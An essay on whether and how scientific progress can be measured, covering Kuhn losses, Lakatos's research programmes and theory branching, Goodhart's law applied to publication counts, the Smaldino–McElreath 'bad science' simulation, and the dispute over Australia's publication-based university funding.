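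This loss was temporary, which is the best reason not to make too much of it. Immanuel Kant in 1755 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1796 suggested that the solar system formed from a cloud of matter. Zittel (1901) calls uniform rotation the fundamental conception of Laplace's theory, though the moons of the two outermost planets then known turned out to orbit in the opposite direction. Astronomers now think that planets form in rotating discs of gas and dust, and Physics Today describes vortices in these discs as places where solid matter gathers. So a defender of the cumulative view can say that Newton's successors eventually explained what Descartes had explained, using Newton's own mechanics.

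Descartes was wrong about what keeps the planets moving, but right that they share a direction because of matter that was turning around the Sun. Physicists gave up this partial truth along with the error, and later had to recover it. So although a realist might reply that nothing was lost in the meantime, since Descartes's vortex never existed, that isn't quite right.

### Stalls and recoveries

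A field could also progress unevenly without losing anything. In 1906 the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem compared scientific progress to a rising tide. Each wave runs up the beach and falls back, so someone who watches for a few seconds may see the water retreating while the tide is rising. Duhem saw theories as ways of classifying experimental laws, and the rising tide represented their gradual approach to a "natural classification".

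Some stalls happen because nobody has the means to go further. The physicist Steven Weinberg argues in The New York Review of Books that nobody could make progress on what matter consists of until chemists could weigh substances accurately. That was more than two thousand years after Democritus proposed atoms, around 400 BC.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought we should assess research programmes, which are series of theories that share a core of assumptions. Researchers protect the core by adjusting their other assumptions. A programme is progressive if each new theory keeps the unrefuted content of the last one and makes further predictions, some of which turn out to be correct. It degenerates if researchers only patch it to fit results they already have. Lakatos thought a degenerating programme could recover, so he did not consider it irrational to stick with one.

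One of his examples was the English chemist William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that every element's atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine was a persistent problem because its measured atomic weight was about 35.5. In 1860, after very careful measurements, the Belgian chemist Jean Stas dismissed the hypothesis as an illusion. In the early twentieth century, scientists discovered that atoms of the same element can have different weights. Natural chlorine contains about three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, which gives an average of (3 × 35 + 37) / 4 = 35.5. Stas's measurements were correct, but he had measured a mixture of atoms whose individual weights nearly fit Prout's hypothesis. Anyone who assessed Prout's programme on its record between 1860 and 1890 would probably have called it a failure.

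How fast science seems to move also depends on what we measure. Daston, in *What is Scientific Truth*, distinguishes three speeds. New findings appear every week, the theories that make sense of them take decades or longer, and basic methods such as experiments and statistical surveys build up over centuries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, findings came so quickly that the websites hosting unreviewed papers struggled with the volume, but Daston expected that fitting them together would take years, if not decades. Counting papers from those years would mostly have measured the new findings.

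Nobody knows in advance how long progress must be measured before its unevenness averages out. Duhem thought the tide was rising, and anyone who measured it for long enough would find that out, but funders have to decide now what to fund. Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, made a similar objection to Lakatos's standards. If a degenerating programme can always recover, the standards never require anyone to abandon it. If Lakatos had set a deadline, he would sometimes have condemned a programme shortly before it recovered, and even fifty years would have been too short for Prout's hypothesis.

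### Two better theories

Waiting does not always help, because two theories may both improve on an older one and still be impossible to rank against each other. Suppose an old theory explains observations a, b and c. One successor explains a, b, c and d, and another explains a, b, c and e. Both explain more than the old theory, but neither explains everything the other does. The German philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller called this "progress branching". Niiniluoto compares it to travelling from New York to San Francisco through either Chicago or St Louis, although Stegmüller rejected the idea that science is approaching the truth as a common destination.

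Things get harder when theories have several virtues in different degrees. Kuhn's list of what scientists value in a theory was accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Here are three imaginary theories with scores out of ten for just two of these:

| Theory | Accuracy | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Old theory | 4 | 3 |
| Theory A | 9 | 4 |
| Theory B | 5 | 9 |

A and B are both better than the old theory in accuracy and scope. To rank them against each other, someone has to decide how much accuracy matters compared with scope. Experiments can correct a theory's scores for accuracy and scope, but they can't determine how to weight them. If accuracy has weight w and scope has weight 1 − w, A scores 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w, and B scores 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w. The two are equal when w is 5/9, so A ranks higher for anyone who gives accuracy more weight than that, and B for anyone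 who gives it less.

The philosopher Isaac Levi found a similar conflict within the search for truth. A hypothesis that rules out more answers tells us more but is also more likely to be wrong. Levi scored hypotheses by

a × I + (1 − a) × P

where I is the information content (from 0 to 1), P is the probability given the evidence, and a is a number between 0 and ½ that represents the scientist's boldness. Suppose a question has eleven possible answers. One hypothesis narrows them down to two and has a probability of 0.5, and another narrows them down to six and has a probability of 0.7. On Levi's measure, their information contents are 0.9 and 0.5. A cautious scientist, with a = 0.2, prefers the safer hypothesis, by 0.66 to 0.58. A bolder one, with a = 0.4, prefers the more informative hypothesis, by 0.66 to 0.62. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if one hypothesis had to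 be both more informative and more probable to count as better, we could not compare most hypotheses at all.

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, argues that science often does better when it keeps several systems going. His main example in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) is the chemistry of burning. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things burn by giving off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier argued that they burn by combining with oxygen, and within a few decades most chemists agreed. Lavoisier's system was much better at accounting for changes in weight, such as the weight metals gain when they burn. But it also had errors, such as the claim that all acids contain oxygen (hydrochloric acid has none). Phlogiston chemists could also explain why metals resemble one another, by saying that they were all rich in phlogiston, while Lavoisier treated the metals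 as elements and had no comparable explanation. Chang thinks chemists gave up phlogiston too early, and that further work on it might have led them sooner to ideas about chemical energy and electrons.

Joseph Priestley, one of the discoverers of oxygen, never accepted Lavoisier's theory. The chemist James Conant later followed Priestley's reasoning through a series of puzzling experiments. In *The History of Science and the History of Knowledge*, Daston (2017) judges that nobody who has read Conant's study could call Priestley irrational.

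It doesn't follow that chemistry would have done better with both systems. Chemists reached the later ideas without phlogiston, and we can't know whether they would have reached them sooner with it. A more general objection to branching is that the branches often rejoin. If someone finds a theory that scores 9 for accuracy and 9 for scope, it is at least as good as A and B in both respects, and the weights no longer matter. Newton did something like this when he brought Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's laws of falling bodies under one theory.

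I think this is right about many cases, but scientists cannot count on it, and until it happens they have to choose weights or leave the question open. In a current example from Daston, machine learning programs may predict some phenomena more accurately while obscuring their causes, and whether this is an improvement depends on whether we care more about prediction or explanation.

### Progress from and progress towards

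Kuhn also rejected the idea that science is on its way to a complete and true account of nature, although everything so far is compatible with it. According to another essay in The New York Review of Books, he accepted that science makes progress but denied that it progresses towards anything. He wanted to replace "evolution-toward-what-we-wish-to-know" with "evolution-from-what-we-know". He was comparing science to evolution in Darwin's theory, in which species adapt to their surroundings without any ideal organism as a target. Weigert (2024) calls Kuhn's version of scientific evolution "goal-less".

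Scientists' aims have changed a good deal, which gives Kuhn some support. Daston notes that medieval scholars required a science to be certain but not to predict accurately. Aristotle's physics was about change in general, including the fall of a stone and the growth of a child. Later physicists stopped looking for a single theory of both, which helped them become extremely good at predicting how stones fall but meant that they had hardly advanced by Aristotle's standard.

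Progress measured from the start can differ from progress measured towards the destination. On a straight 100 km road, a traveller 40 km from home has 60 km to go. On open ground, a traveller 40 km from home could be anywhere from 60 to 140 km from the same destination.

Niiniluoto proposes a compromise. He argues that real progress is forward-looking, because scientists make it by getting closer to an answer they don't yet know. But since they don't know the answer, they can only estimate their progress by looking back at the evidence they have. Each inquiry also has its own target, which scientists redefine as the problem changes, so the target doesn't have to be a final theory of everything. Levi called such goals "myopic" rather than "messianic". This view concedes to Kuhn that science may have no overall destination, but it still allows us to say that astronomers have got closer to the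 truth about the planets' orbits.

Bakshi's 2025 draft *on scientific progress* proposes dropping the target. Suppose a runner training for a 26.2-mile marathon runs 15 miles one week and 17 the next. We could say that the runner is now 9.2 miles short of the goal instead of 11.2, or just that 17 miles is an improvement on 15. Bakshi wants to describe science in the second way. A development is progress for a group of scientists if and only if it improves their inquiry, and what counts as an improvement depends on the context. One might object that without the marathon there is no reason to prefer 17 miles to 13. Bakshi replies that the norms of long-distance running supply the direction, and that the norms of asking and answering questions do the same in science.

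Bakshi's main complaint about existing accounts is that they rely on the line between what constitutes progress and what only promotes it. They need this line to deal with methods, which they class as only promoting progress. A new technique is not itself a truth or an explanation, but scientists value techniques highly. About eighty of the hundred most-cited papers are about methods, and the most-cited paper of all, on measuring the protein in a solution, has roughly 85 times as many citations as Einstein's first paper on special relativity. Bakshi's argument against the distinction runs as follows:

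1. If everything that promotes progress counts as progress in science, too much counts. Robert E. Lee's defeat at Appomattox helped to end the American Civil War, and peace is good for research, so the defeat would be scientific progress.
2. If nothing that merely promotes progress counts, then Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to simplify calculations about particles, were not scientific progress either.
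3. So some things that promote progress must count and others must not. Bird suggests that those "directly connected" to the aim of science count.
4. If "directly connected" means that the development itself adds to knowledge, then it constitutes progress after all. If it means something else, nobody has explained what.

Bakshi concludes that the distinction is incoherent, but the argument doesn't show that. Dellsén can accept that neither Appomattox nor Feynman diagrams constituted progress, and add that the diagrams promoted far more of it. This position is coherent, even if it sounds odd. The argument does show that Bird needs to explain what "directly connected" means. Bakshi needs to explain something similar, because peace and research money also make inquiry go better for the scientists involved. To exclude them, Bakshi has to say which improvements are in the inquiry itself, and referring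 to norms and context doesn't settle this.

### Judging past science by present science

Even people who don't believe in a final destination can treat present-day science as one. *The Whig Interpretation of History* (Butterfield, 1931) criticised fellow historians for dividing people in the past into those who helped progress and those who stood in its way. Such a historian might draw a line from Martin Luther to modern liberty and forget that the line is only a mental device. Butterfield thought that the modern world came out of clashes between parties, often with a result neither side had wanted, and that close study of the past shows "how crooked and perverse the ways of progress are".

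Professional historians of science largely accepted this. Daston writes that the discipline disapproves of using past science to serve present science and tries to understand old theories in their own terms. The historian David Lindberg held that we should judge a theory by how well it dealt with the problems of its own day.

Weinberg calls Lindberg's position nonsense. He argues that the point of science is to understand the world, and that we can say with complete confidence that Copernicus was right about the solar system and Ptolemy's followers were wrong. This is a good reply for science because the planets moved in the same way in 1500 as they do now, but it would be a bad reply for politics. Butterfield, the critic of Whig history, may have felt this difference between science and politics too. He went on to write that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything since the rise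 of Christianity", which puzzled Jardine (2003).

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. A historian explaining why Priestley believed in phlogiston has to set aside what chemists found out later, while someone judging whether chemistry improved has to use that knowledge. But Weinberg's own verdicts don't put past scientists in a single order. He thinks that Democritus was right about atoms but had no idea how to test the claim, and that Ptolemy was wrong about the solar system but right that a theory must agree with observations numerically. Which of them contributed more depends on how we weigh correct answers against good methods.

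### Krauss's case for accumulation

Krauss's *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* (2024) is the most direct recent challenge to Kuhn. Krauss examined over 750 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel Prizes, and found that scientists had abandoned only 1% of them. He also found that scientists had not completely abandoned any major field, such as chemistry, or any major method or instrument used across fields, such as chromatography. *Science of science* makes the same argument about methods and fields, and points out that Kuhn's cases came largely from physics up to the early twentieth century.

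These data bear on whether progress is cumulative, but hardly at all on the other three claims. Scientists could have made the 750 discoveries at a steady rate or in bursts. They could have kept all of them and still been unable to rank rival theories. A perfectly cumulative record would fit Kuhn's idea of progress from what we know as well as it fits progress towards the truth.

Krauss has good evidence that science accumulates, contrary to the popular version of Kuhn in which each revolution discards everything before it. The evidence against Kuhn losses is weaker. A test that counts only complete abandonment would miss the loss of Descartes's explanation, because astronomy survived as a field and astronomers kept their telescopes. The list of discoveries also draws heavily on Nobel Prizes, which are usually awarded after a result has held up, so it will tend to leave out ideas that scientists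 once admired and later dropped. A better test would start with what scientists in, say, 1700 and 1850 considered their greatest achievements and trace what happened to them.

Krauss considers methods and instruments the most compelling evidence of continuity. Daston agrees that scientists rarely abandon a way of finding things out, though they may use it less. But she thinks theories are less durable. Siding with Krauss on methods and with Kuhn on theories would be consistent.

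### What this means for a single number

If scientists can lose explanations as well as gain them, a measure of progress must be able to fall, which rules out a running total of papers. The number of solved problems can fall, but Stuart and Winters, in *Learning Curves in Orbit*, describe two difficulties with using it to compare science before and after a revolution. A new paradigm usually starts with few solved problems, so the number would drop at first even if the change was a great improvement. Scientists also change their minds about which problems are significant, so the counts before and after would cover different things.

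Unevenness in time is less of an obstacle to measuring progress with a single number. The number could still be correct, but only for a stated period, and a short period can misrepresent a longer one. A long series is therefore more informative than the latest value, although even a long series ending in 1890 would have undervalued Prout's hypothesis.

Branching means that the combined score depends on weights. In the example of theories A and B, A wins by 7.5 to 6.2 if accuracy has a weight of 0.7, but B wins by 7.4 to 6 if the weight is 0.4. Someone who publishes only the combined score has chosen the weights for readers, who cannot tell whether they would have chosen the same ones. Publishing separate scores for accuracy and scope avoids this problem but gives two numbers instead of one.

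Without a fixed destination, no number can measure how much of science is finished. A number could still measure how far a field has come since a given date, as the runner can compare this week's distance with last week's. Niiniluoto's local targets allow a little more, since physicists measuring a particular constant can estimate how close they are to its true value. But to combine their progress with progress on the origin of life, someone would again have to decide how much each question matters.

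## How a measure fails when it is rewarded

Goodhart's law describes what happens when a measure becomes a target, but not why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A university that hires or pays people by their paper counts could run into all four, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

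### Four ways a paper count can fail

Regressional failure can happen even if nobody changes their behaviour. A researcher's paper count depends partly on how much they contribute to science and partly on noise, such as how long their experiments take and how lucky they are with referees. Some of this noise is unavoidable. As *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out, a journal would ideally know whether a result will replicate before accepting it, but that information doesn't exist yet. A committee that picks the candidates with the highest counts therefore picks people who contribute a lot, but also people who were helped by the noise.

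Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model is M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the goal. Put paper counts on the same scale as contribution, and suppose that contribution and noise are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. If we measure everything from the average, the expected contribution of someone with count m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) = m/2

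So if a candidate's count is two units above average, the committee should expect a contribution only one unit above average, because the other unit is, on average, noise.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest of the four failures to overcome, because a committee that knows how noisy the count is can discount it. If all the counts are equally noisy, the discount doesn't change the ranking, because it shrinks every candidate's distance from the average by the same proportion. But the ranking can change when noise differs between fields. If a candidate is two units above average in a field where the noise has three times the variance of contribution, the expected contribution is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. A candidate who is only 1.5 units above average in a field where the two variances are equal is the better choice, with an expected contribution of 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

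How badly a measure fails also depends on how its noise is distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed noise produces only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. The failure is much worse if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than contribution, which means that enormous errors are rare but enormous contributions are much rarer. Among the highest counts, contribution then tends to fall as the count rises. A researcher with a fairly high count may well have got there partly by contributing a lot, but someone with several hundred papers in a year almost certainly got there some other way, perhaps by being listed as an author on a huge collaboration's papers, so their expected contribution is closer to average.

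Extremal failure happens when a committee relies on the count outside the range where anyone has checked it. Suppose a university's researchers publish between one and four papers a year, and the true relationship between papers and contribution is

contribution = n − n²/40

for n papers a year. Four papers give 3.6 units, so "one unit per paper" looks about right. The university then recruits someone who publishes 40 papers a year, expecting 40 units, and gets none, because 40²/40 is also 40. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency: the curve was always bent, but the bend was too small to see in the data. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where a different process takes over. For example, someone with 40 papers a year may have stopped doing research and started running a large laboratory and signing its papers. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failure harder to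 anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sharp.

In causal failure, the university raises the count in a way that doesn't depend on students contributing more. For example, it might tell every doctoral student to divide their thesis into three papers instead of the usual one. The count triples, but the research is the same. The count can still be used to compare the university's own students, because everyone's has tripled, but not to compare them with students at other universities or in earlier years. If the university made every student publish exactly three papers, whatever they had found, the count would no longer distinguish between students.

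Adversarial failure involves people who have their own aims and know how others will judge them. Two researchers who each write three papers a year can agree to list each other as co-authors, which gives them six each. An honest colleague who writes five then ranks below both. Fire and Guestrin also list writing shorter papers, which raises the count, and citing oneself, which can raise the h-index. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify the "cobra effect" as adversarial failure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

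*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) sorts these mechanisms into two pairs. Regressional and extremal failures are mistakes of inference, in which the committee misreads counts that nobody has altered. Causal and adversarial failures happen because someone acts to change the counts. Better statistics can do much to reduce mistakes of inference, but they help less when two colleagues swap authorships, because the colleagues can adapt to any new formula. To address this, the university has to check who did the work or reduce the reward.

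### Paying for what can be counted

Researchers can also respond to a reward for papers without any trickery, by spending their time differently. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the simplest case there are two tasks, and an hour of either is equally tiring. If the employer pays only for the measured task, the employee gains by moving hours to it from the other. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary and rely on the employee's willingness to do some of both.

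Suppose a researcher can spend twelve months writing either six fragments, each worth 1 unit to science, or one full study worth 10. On a fixed salary, a researcher who cares at all about the value of the work will write the full study. If the university pays per paper and the researcher cares only about pay, they will write the six fragments, which raises the paper count from 1 to 6 but lowers the value to science from 10 to 6.

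Most researchers probably care about both. Let p be the reward for each paper, and let v be how much the researcher cares about each unit of scientific value, whether out of curiosity or because colleagues notice good work. The fragments are worth 6p + 6v to the researcher and the full study is worth p + 10v. The researcher writes the full study as long as

p + 10v > 6p + 6v, or p < 0.8v

Paying per paper does no harm until the reward passes this threshold, when the researcher stops doing full studies. Because v differs from person to person, a university that kept raising the reward would lose its full studies gradually, starting with those by the researchers who cared least about them.

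According to John and colleagues, economists repeatedly conclude that weaker rewards work best when employees can distort the measure being rewarded. They think this is why so many companies pay fixed wages instead of paying for measured performance.

However, the example assumes that the full study is certain to succeed. If it had an even chance of producing nothing, its expected value would be 5, and the fragments would be better for science too. A reward for papers can also motivate someone who would otherwise do no research, raising their contribution from 0 to 6. *Building less-flawed metrics* credits metrics with improvements in medicine, education and academia. So under Holmström and Milgrom's model, rewarding papers can help or harm science, depending on what researchers would otherwise have done with the time.

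### Selection without cheating

Bad methods could spread even if no researcher responded to a reward. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated laboratories that never cheat and never change their methods to get ahead. Methods that produce more papers still spread, because productive laboratories train more of the people who start new laboratories.

The simulation has 100 laboratories. Each has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. Leaving out replications, each time step works as follows:

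1. Each laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e. Careful work takes longer, so careful laboratories start fewer studies.
2. The study tests a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true.
3. If the hypothesis is true, the result is positive with probability W. If it is false, the result is positive with probability W / (1 + (1 − W)e), which falls as effort rises.
4. The laboratory publishes every positive result and no negative ones, and scores one point per paper.
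5. The program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten again and copies the one with the most points. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods, with occasional small random changes.

All laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The formulas give these results for three levels of effort:

| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are false |
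|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

A laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers as one with an effort of 75, so the simulation copies it more often. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and ran the simulation for a million steps, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. When they held effort fixed and let power change, laboratories ended up declaring every hypothesis true, an outcome the researchers admit is unrealistic.

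The less careful laboratory also makes slightly more true discoveries, about 0.06 per step compared with 0.05, because it runs more studies with the same power. But it publishes about five times as many false findings. The harm in this model is therefore that readers can no longer tell which findings to believe, even though laboratories keep making true discoveries.

In some runs, laboratories lost 100 points when one of their findings failed to replicate. Effort still fell to a low level, even when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful laboratories could score higher on average, but some careless laboratories avoided failed replications by luck and had the highest scores of all. Their methods kept spreading because the program copies the top scorer out of ten.

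In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) reported a new version of the simulation, which Kohrt's team wrote from the published description. It gave the same main result but exposed a coding error in the original. In some runs, laboratories were supposed to inherit their own replication rates, but the original program did not use those rates. With the error fixed, replications rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 steps, because laboratories could publish them whatever the outcome. The replications became increasingly careless, and once effort had fallen far enough, careless new research was rewarded more and replication declined again. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction but maintained that their conclusions still held.

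The simulation shows that the process could happen, but not how strong it is in real science. Smaldino and McElreath think the result is robust as long as either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort speeds up output, though they did not present a full sensitivity analysis. The first assumption accounts for most of the difference in the table. If laboratories could publish every study, positive or negative, a laboratory with an effort of 15 would publish only about 1.2 times as many papers as one with an effort of 75. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a follow-up from 2019, examines how common or prestigious negative results would have to be to counteract the decline. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that real careers depend on the quality of a person's work and the esteem of their peers, which may be enough to keep methods good in some fields.

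Their historical evidence only partly supports the model. They gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved despite decades of appeals for larger samples. The lack of improvement fits the idea that incentives hold methods back. But if careless methods had been spreading throughout, one might expect power to have fallen, and it did not.

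### When a proxy holds

According to John and colleagues, a proxy comes under pressure when rewards or selection depend on it and there are ways to raise it that do not serve the goal equally well. A proxy may therefore remain reliable if either condition is weak.

The second condition is weak when the measure has a tight causal link to the goal, so that it is hard to raise one without the other. Papers in general lack such a link, but some come closer than others. A mathematician who publishes a false proof of a famous conjecture is unlikely to get credit for long, because other mathematicians will check it and can usually settle whether it is correct. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) defines the effective cost of checking a claim as c/κ, where c is the work required and κ, between 0 and 1, is how decisive the result would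 be. A proof that takes 300 hours to check, with a κ of 1, has an effective cost of 300, while a noisy experiment that takes only 50 hours to check, with a κ of 0.1, has an effective cost of 500.

Low stakes weaken the first condition. In the example with the fragments, a reward below 0.8v changed nothing.

If the stakes have to be high, audits can help. In You and colleagues' model, a researcher spends a share e of their effort on getting things right and the rest on making the paper look good. Reviewers properly check a share q of papers. The researcher's payoff is

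f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e)

where f is the return on sound work and γ is the return on appearances when nobody checks. To see how this behaves, take f(e) = 2e − e², which makes the best choice e = 1 − (1 − q)γ/2, or zero if that is negative. If γ is 2, the share of effort that goes into sound work equals the share of papers that reviewers check. If γ is 4, researchers put no effort into sound work until reviewers check more than half of all papers.

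Rewarding papers also makes auditing harder because it increases submissions. If a conference receives 1,000 papers that each take ten hours to check, reviewers with 5,000 hours in total can check half of them. If submissions double, they can check only a quarter, and when γ is 2, the share of effort spent on sound work also falls from a half to a quarter. You et al. are especially worried about this because language models make plausible papers easier to write.

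They also calculate the correlation between reviewers' scores and the true value of papers as 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r), where q is the share of papers checked and r is the variance of the reviewers' errors divided by the variance of true value. If r is 1, checking half the papers raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.89. This is too optimistic if reviewers check some papers fully and others not at all. The formula reduces the error on every paper, but the error on unchecked papers would stay the same. In that case, (1 − q)² should be 1 − q, and the correlation rises only to 0.82.

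A committee can also average several measures. If four measures have independent errors, each as large as in the regressional example, the errors partly cancel. The committee can then expect a candidate who scores two units above average to be 1.6 units above average in contribution, instead of 1. But the errors in the usual measures are not independent. Adding a colleague's name to a well-cited paper can raise that colleague's paper count, citation count and h-index at once. People also find ways to game new measures, which leads evaluators to add or adjust measures again. John and colleagues call this cycle the "proxy treadmill".

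A measure can inflate and still be useful. If every researcher doubled their paper count by splitting each paper in two, their ranking would stay the same. John and colleagues accept that some proxies remain informative as they inflate, but they consider publication metrics less informative than they used to be.

### A law or a tendency

These exceptions support the objection that Goodhart's law is a tendency rather than a law. When the noise is normally distributed, a higher count still means a higher expected contribution, however selective the committee is. Researchers also do not change what they do if the reward is small enough.

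John and colleagues would agree with much of this. They define proxy failure as any divergence between a proxy and its goal, even a partial one, and claim only that the pressure towards it is universal. They show how widely it occurs with examples from very different systems. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails. Live rats without tails began to appear, and some residents bred rats for the money. In some species of fish, females prefer redder males because the usual red pigments are thought to indicate health, but some males have evolved a different red pigment that may be easier to produce. Fish do not plan to deceive anyone, so proxy failure does not require bad intentions, as Smaldino and McElreath also found for laboratories.

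John and colleagues claim that a proxy diverges from its goal when nothing counterbalances or constrains the pressure to optimize it. This claim is so general that it is hard to test. They can explain any paper count that fails by saying the pressure was too strong, and any that holds by saying something constrained the pressure. The claim can rule out an outcome only if someone measures the pressure and the constraints separately. They also say that their hypothesis linking failure to complexity still needs rigorous testing, and that they don't know what a formal model of the whole mechanism would look like.

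The article by John and colleagues appeared with about twenty commentaries, some of which challenged its scope. One commentator objected to treating natural selection and human design as the same process, because selection can only eliminate bad proxies, whereas people can design better ones. Another thought academia was worse off than the article suggested, because different groups within it reinforce each other's failures. George Ainslie suggested that a proxy can become a goal in its own right. If researchers have come to want long publication lists for their own sake, reducing the official reward would change their behaviour less than the example with the fragments implies.

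John and colleagues expect proxy failure to last longest where the institution that sets the measure faces few constraints itself. A company that pays bonuses for the wrong thing loses money and may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to notice. University managers have less reason to notice. If universities compete in rankings based on papers and citations, one that hires researchers who publish many fragmentary papers may rise, and its managers could reasonably conclude that the policy is working.

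## What researchers did when their papers were counted

In 1995 the Australian government began to base part of its university funding on the number of publications, and researchers still disagree about how this affected Australian science. The dispute matters outside Australia because people who warn against paying for papers often use the case as their main example.

### Australia's funding formula

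Linda Butler, who studied research policy at the Australian National University, describes Australia's scheme in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (2004). Universities began reporting their publications to a national collection in 1993. Two years later the government added the counts to its formula for distributing research money, alongside research income and numbers of postgraduates. Universities received the same amount for a breakthrough in *Nature* as for a minor article in a little-read journal. A publication earned a university 761 Australian dollars in 1996, 1,089 in 2000 and 3,307 in 2002. Butler notes in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003) that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it.

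To see how researchers responded, Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index into quarters by how often other papers cited their articles. She then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter:

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
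| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least-cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Output rose in every quarter of the journals, but most in those where an extra article is probably easiest to place. Butler found a broadly similar pattern across fields. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO were not subject to the formula, and their output showed no turning point at that time. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers rose no faster than before.

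These checks make it likely that the universities were responding to something the other sectors didn't face, but they don't show that it was the formula. Reforms in 1988 had turned colleges and institutes of technology into universities, and the whole university sector was facing more evaluation of every kind. But most of the extra papers came from the older universities, so the reforms can't be the main explanation unless they also changed how those universities worked.

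Butler's more serious claim, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), was that Australia's citation impact had fallen relative to other countries while its share of the papers in the index had risen by 25% in a decade. Australia dropped from sixth of eleven wealthy countries for citation impact in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening. Butler concluded that researchers were publishing more papers with less impact because universities and funders were rewarding the number of papers with little attention to quality.

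The dates are a problem for this conclusion, because Australia had already fallen to tenth place two years before the formula began paying for papers. In 1996 the Australian Academy of Science published an inquiry into the decline, *The Impact of Australian Science* (Grigg, 1996), with Butler as an adviser. The inquiry tested explanations such as an ageing workforce, a shift to applied research and inadequate funding, but not payment for papers. The Academy thought the most likely cause was that younger Australian researchers had weaker ties to leading colleagues overseas. Denmark, Norway and Sweden had seen similar declines, though Australia's affected an unusually large number of fields.

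Butler could reply that she blamed a wider "culture of evaluation" and not just the formula. Part of her evidence was a comparison of two universities that had adopted different ways of managing research in the late 1980s. A change in culture could explain a decline that began before 1995. But a culture has no starting date, so it is hard to compare Australian science before and after it.

Even the formula's starting date is debatable. *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) dates the link between papers and funding to 1993, when the national collection began. The first payments came in 1995, and a researcher who started a project in response might not have published it until 1997. The papers of 1994 could therefore be an early effect of the policy or part of the trend before it, depending on the starting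 date used. Butler's five-year windows make the two harder to separate, because the 1991–95 window includes years before and after the start, whether that is 1993 or 1995.

### The 2017 reanalysis

In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017), Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series and rejected its main conclusions. They found that Australia had improved both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research after it introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They also had trouble finding a decline in impact when they reconstructed Butler's data. They concluded that if paying for output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

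The journal printed a reply from Butler, who argued that they had misunderstood the Australian context, along with comments by Jochen Gläser, Diana Hicks, Ben Martin, and Kaare Aagaard and Jesper Schneider. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, asked how two analyses of the same country could reach opposite conclusions.

The difference between average and total impact may cause some confusion. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers with five citations each. Once its researchers are rewarded for each paper, they write the same 100 papers plus 40 minor ones with two citations each. Total citations rise from 500 to 580, but the average falls from 5 to about 4.1. Someone could call this a decline in quality even though every good paper still exists. When Butler first presented the Australian figures, some people argued that the extra papers in minor journals were harmless because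 output in the best journals had grown too. Butler answered that the government had meant the formula to reward quality, which a count does not measure. But the difference between average and total impact can't explain the whole disagreement, because van den Besselaar and colleagues found that quality had risen as well.

Longer series also have a weakness as evidence about a policy, because other things have more time to change. From 2001, the Australian government nearly tripled the money it distributed by formula. Databases also change. *An Australian "productivity boom"?* (2018) attributes a later surge in Australian papers largely to the expanded coverage of the Web of Science, the successor to the Science Citation Index, which was trying to keep up with competitors. The expansion raised the counts of virtually every country, so it distorts Australia's total more than its share of the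 world's papers.

Butler's finding that output rose, and rose most in little-cited journals, still holds up fairly well despite the dispute. The claim that the formula lowered the impact of Australian research doesn't hold up, because the decline started too early for the formula to have caused it and a later team could not reproduce the decline.

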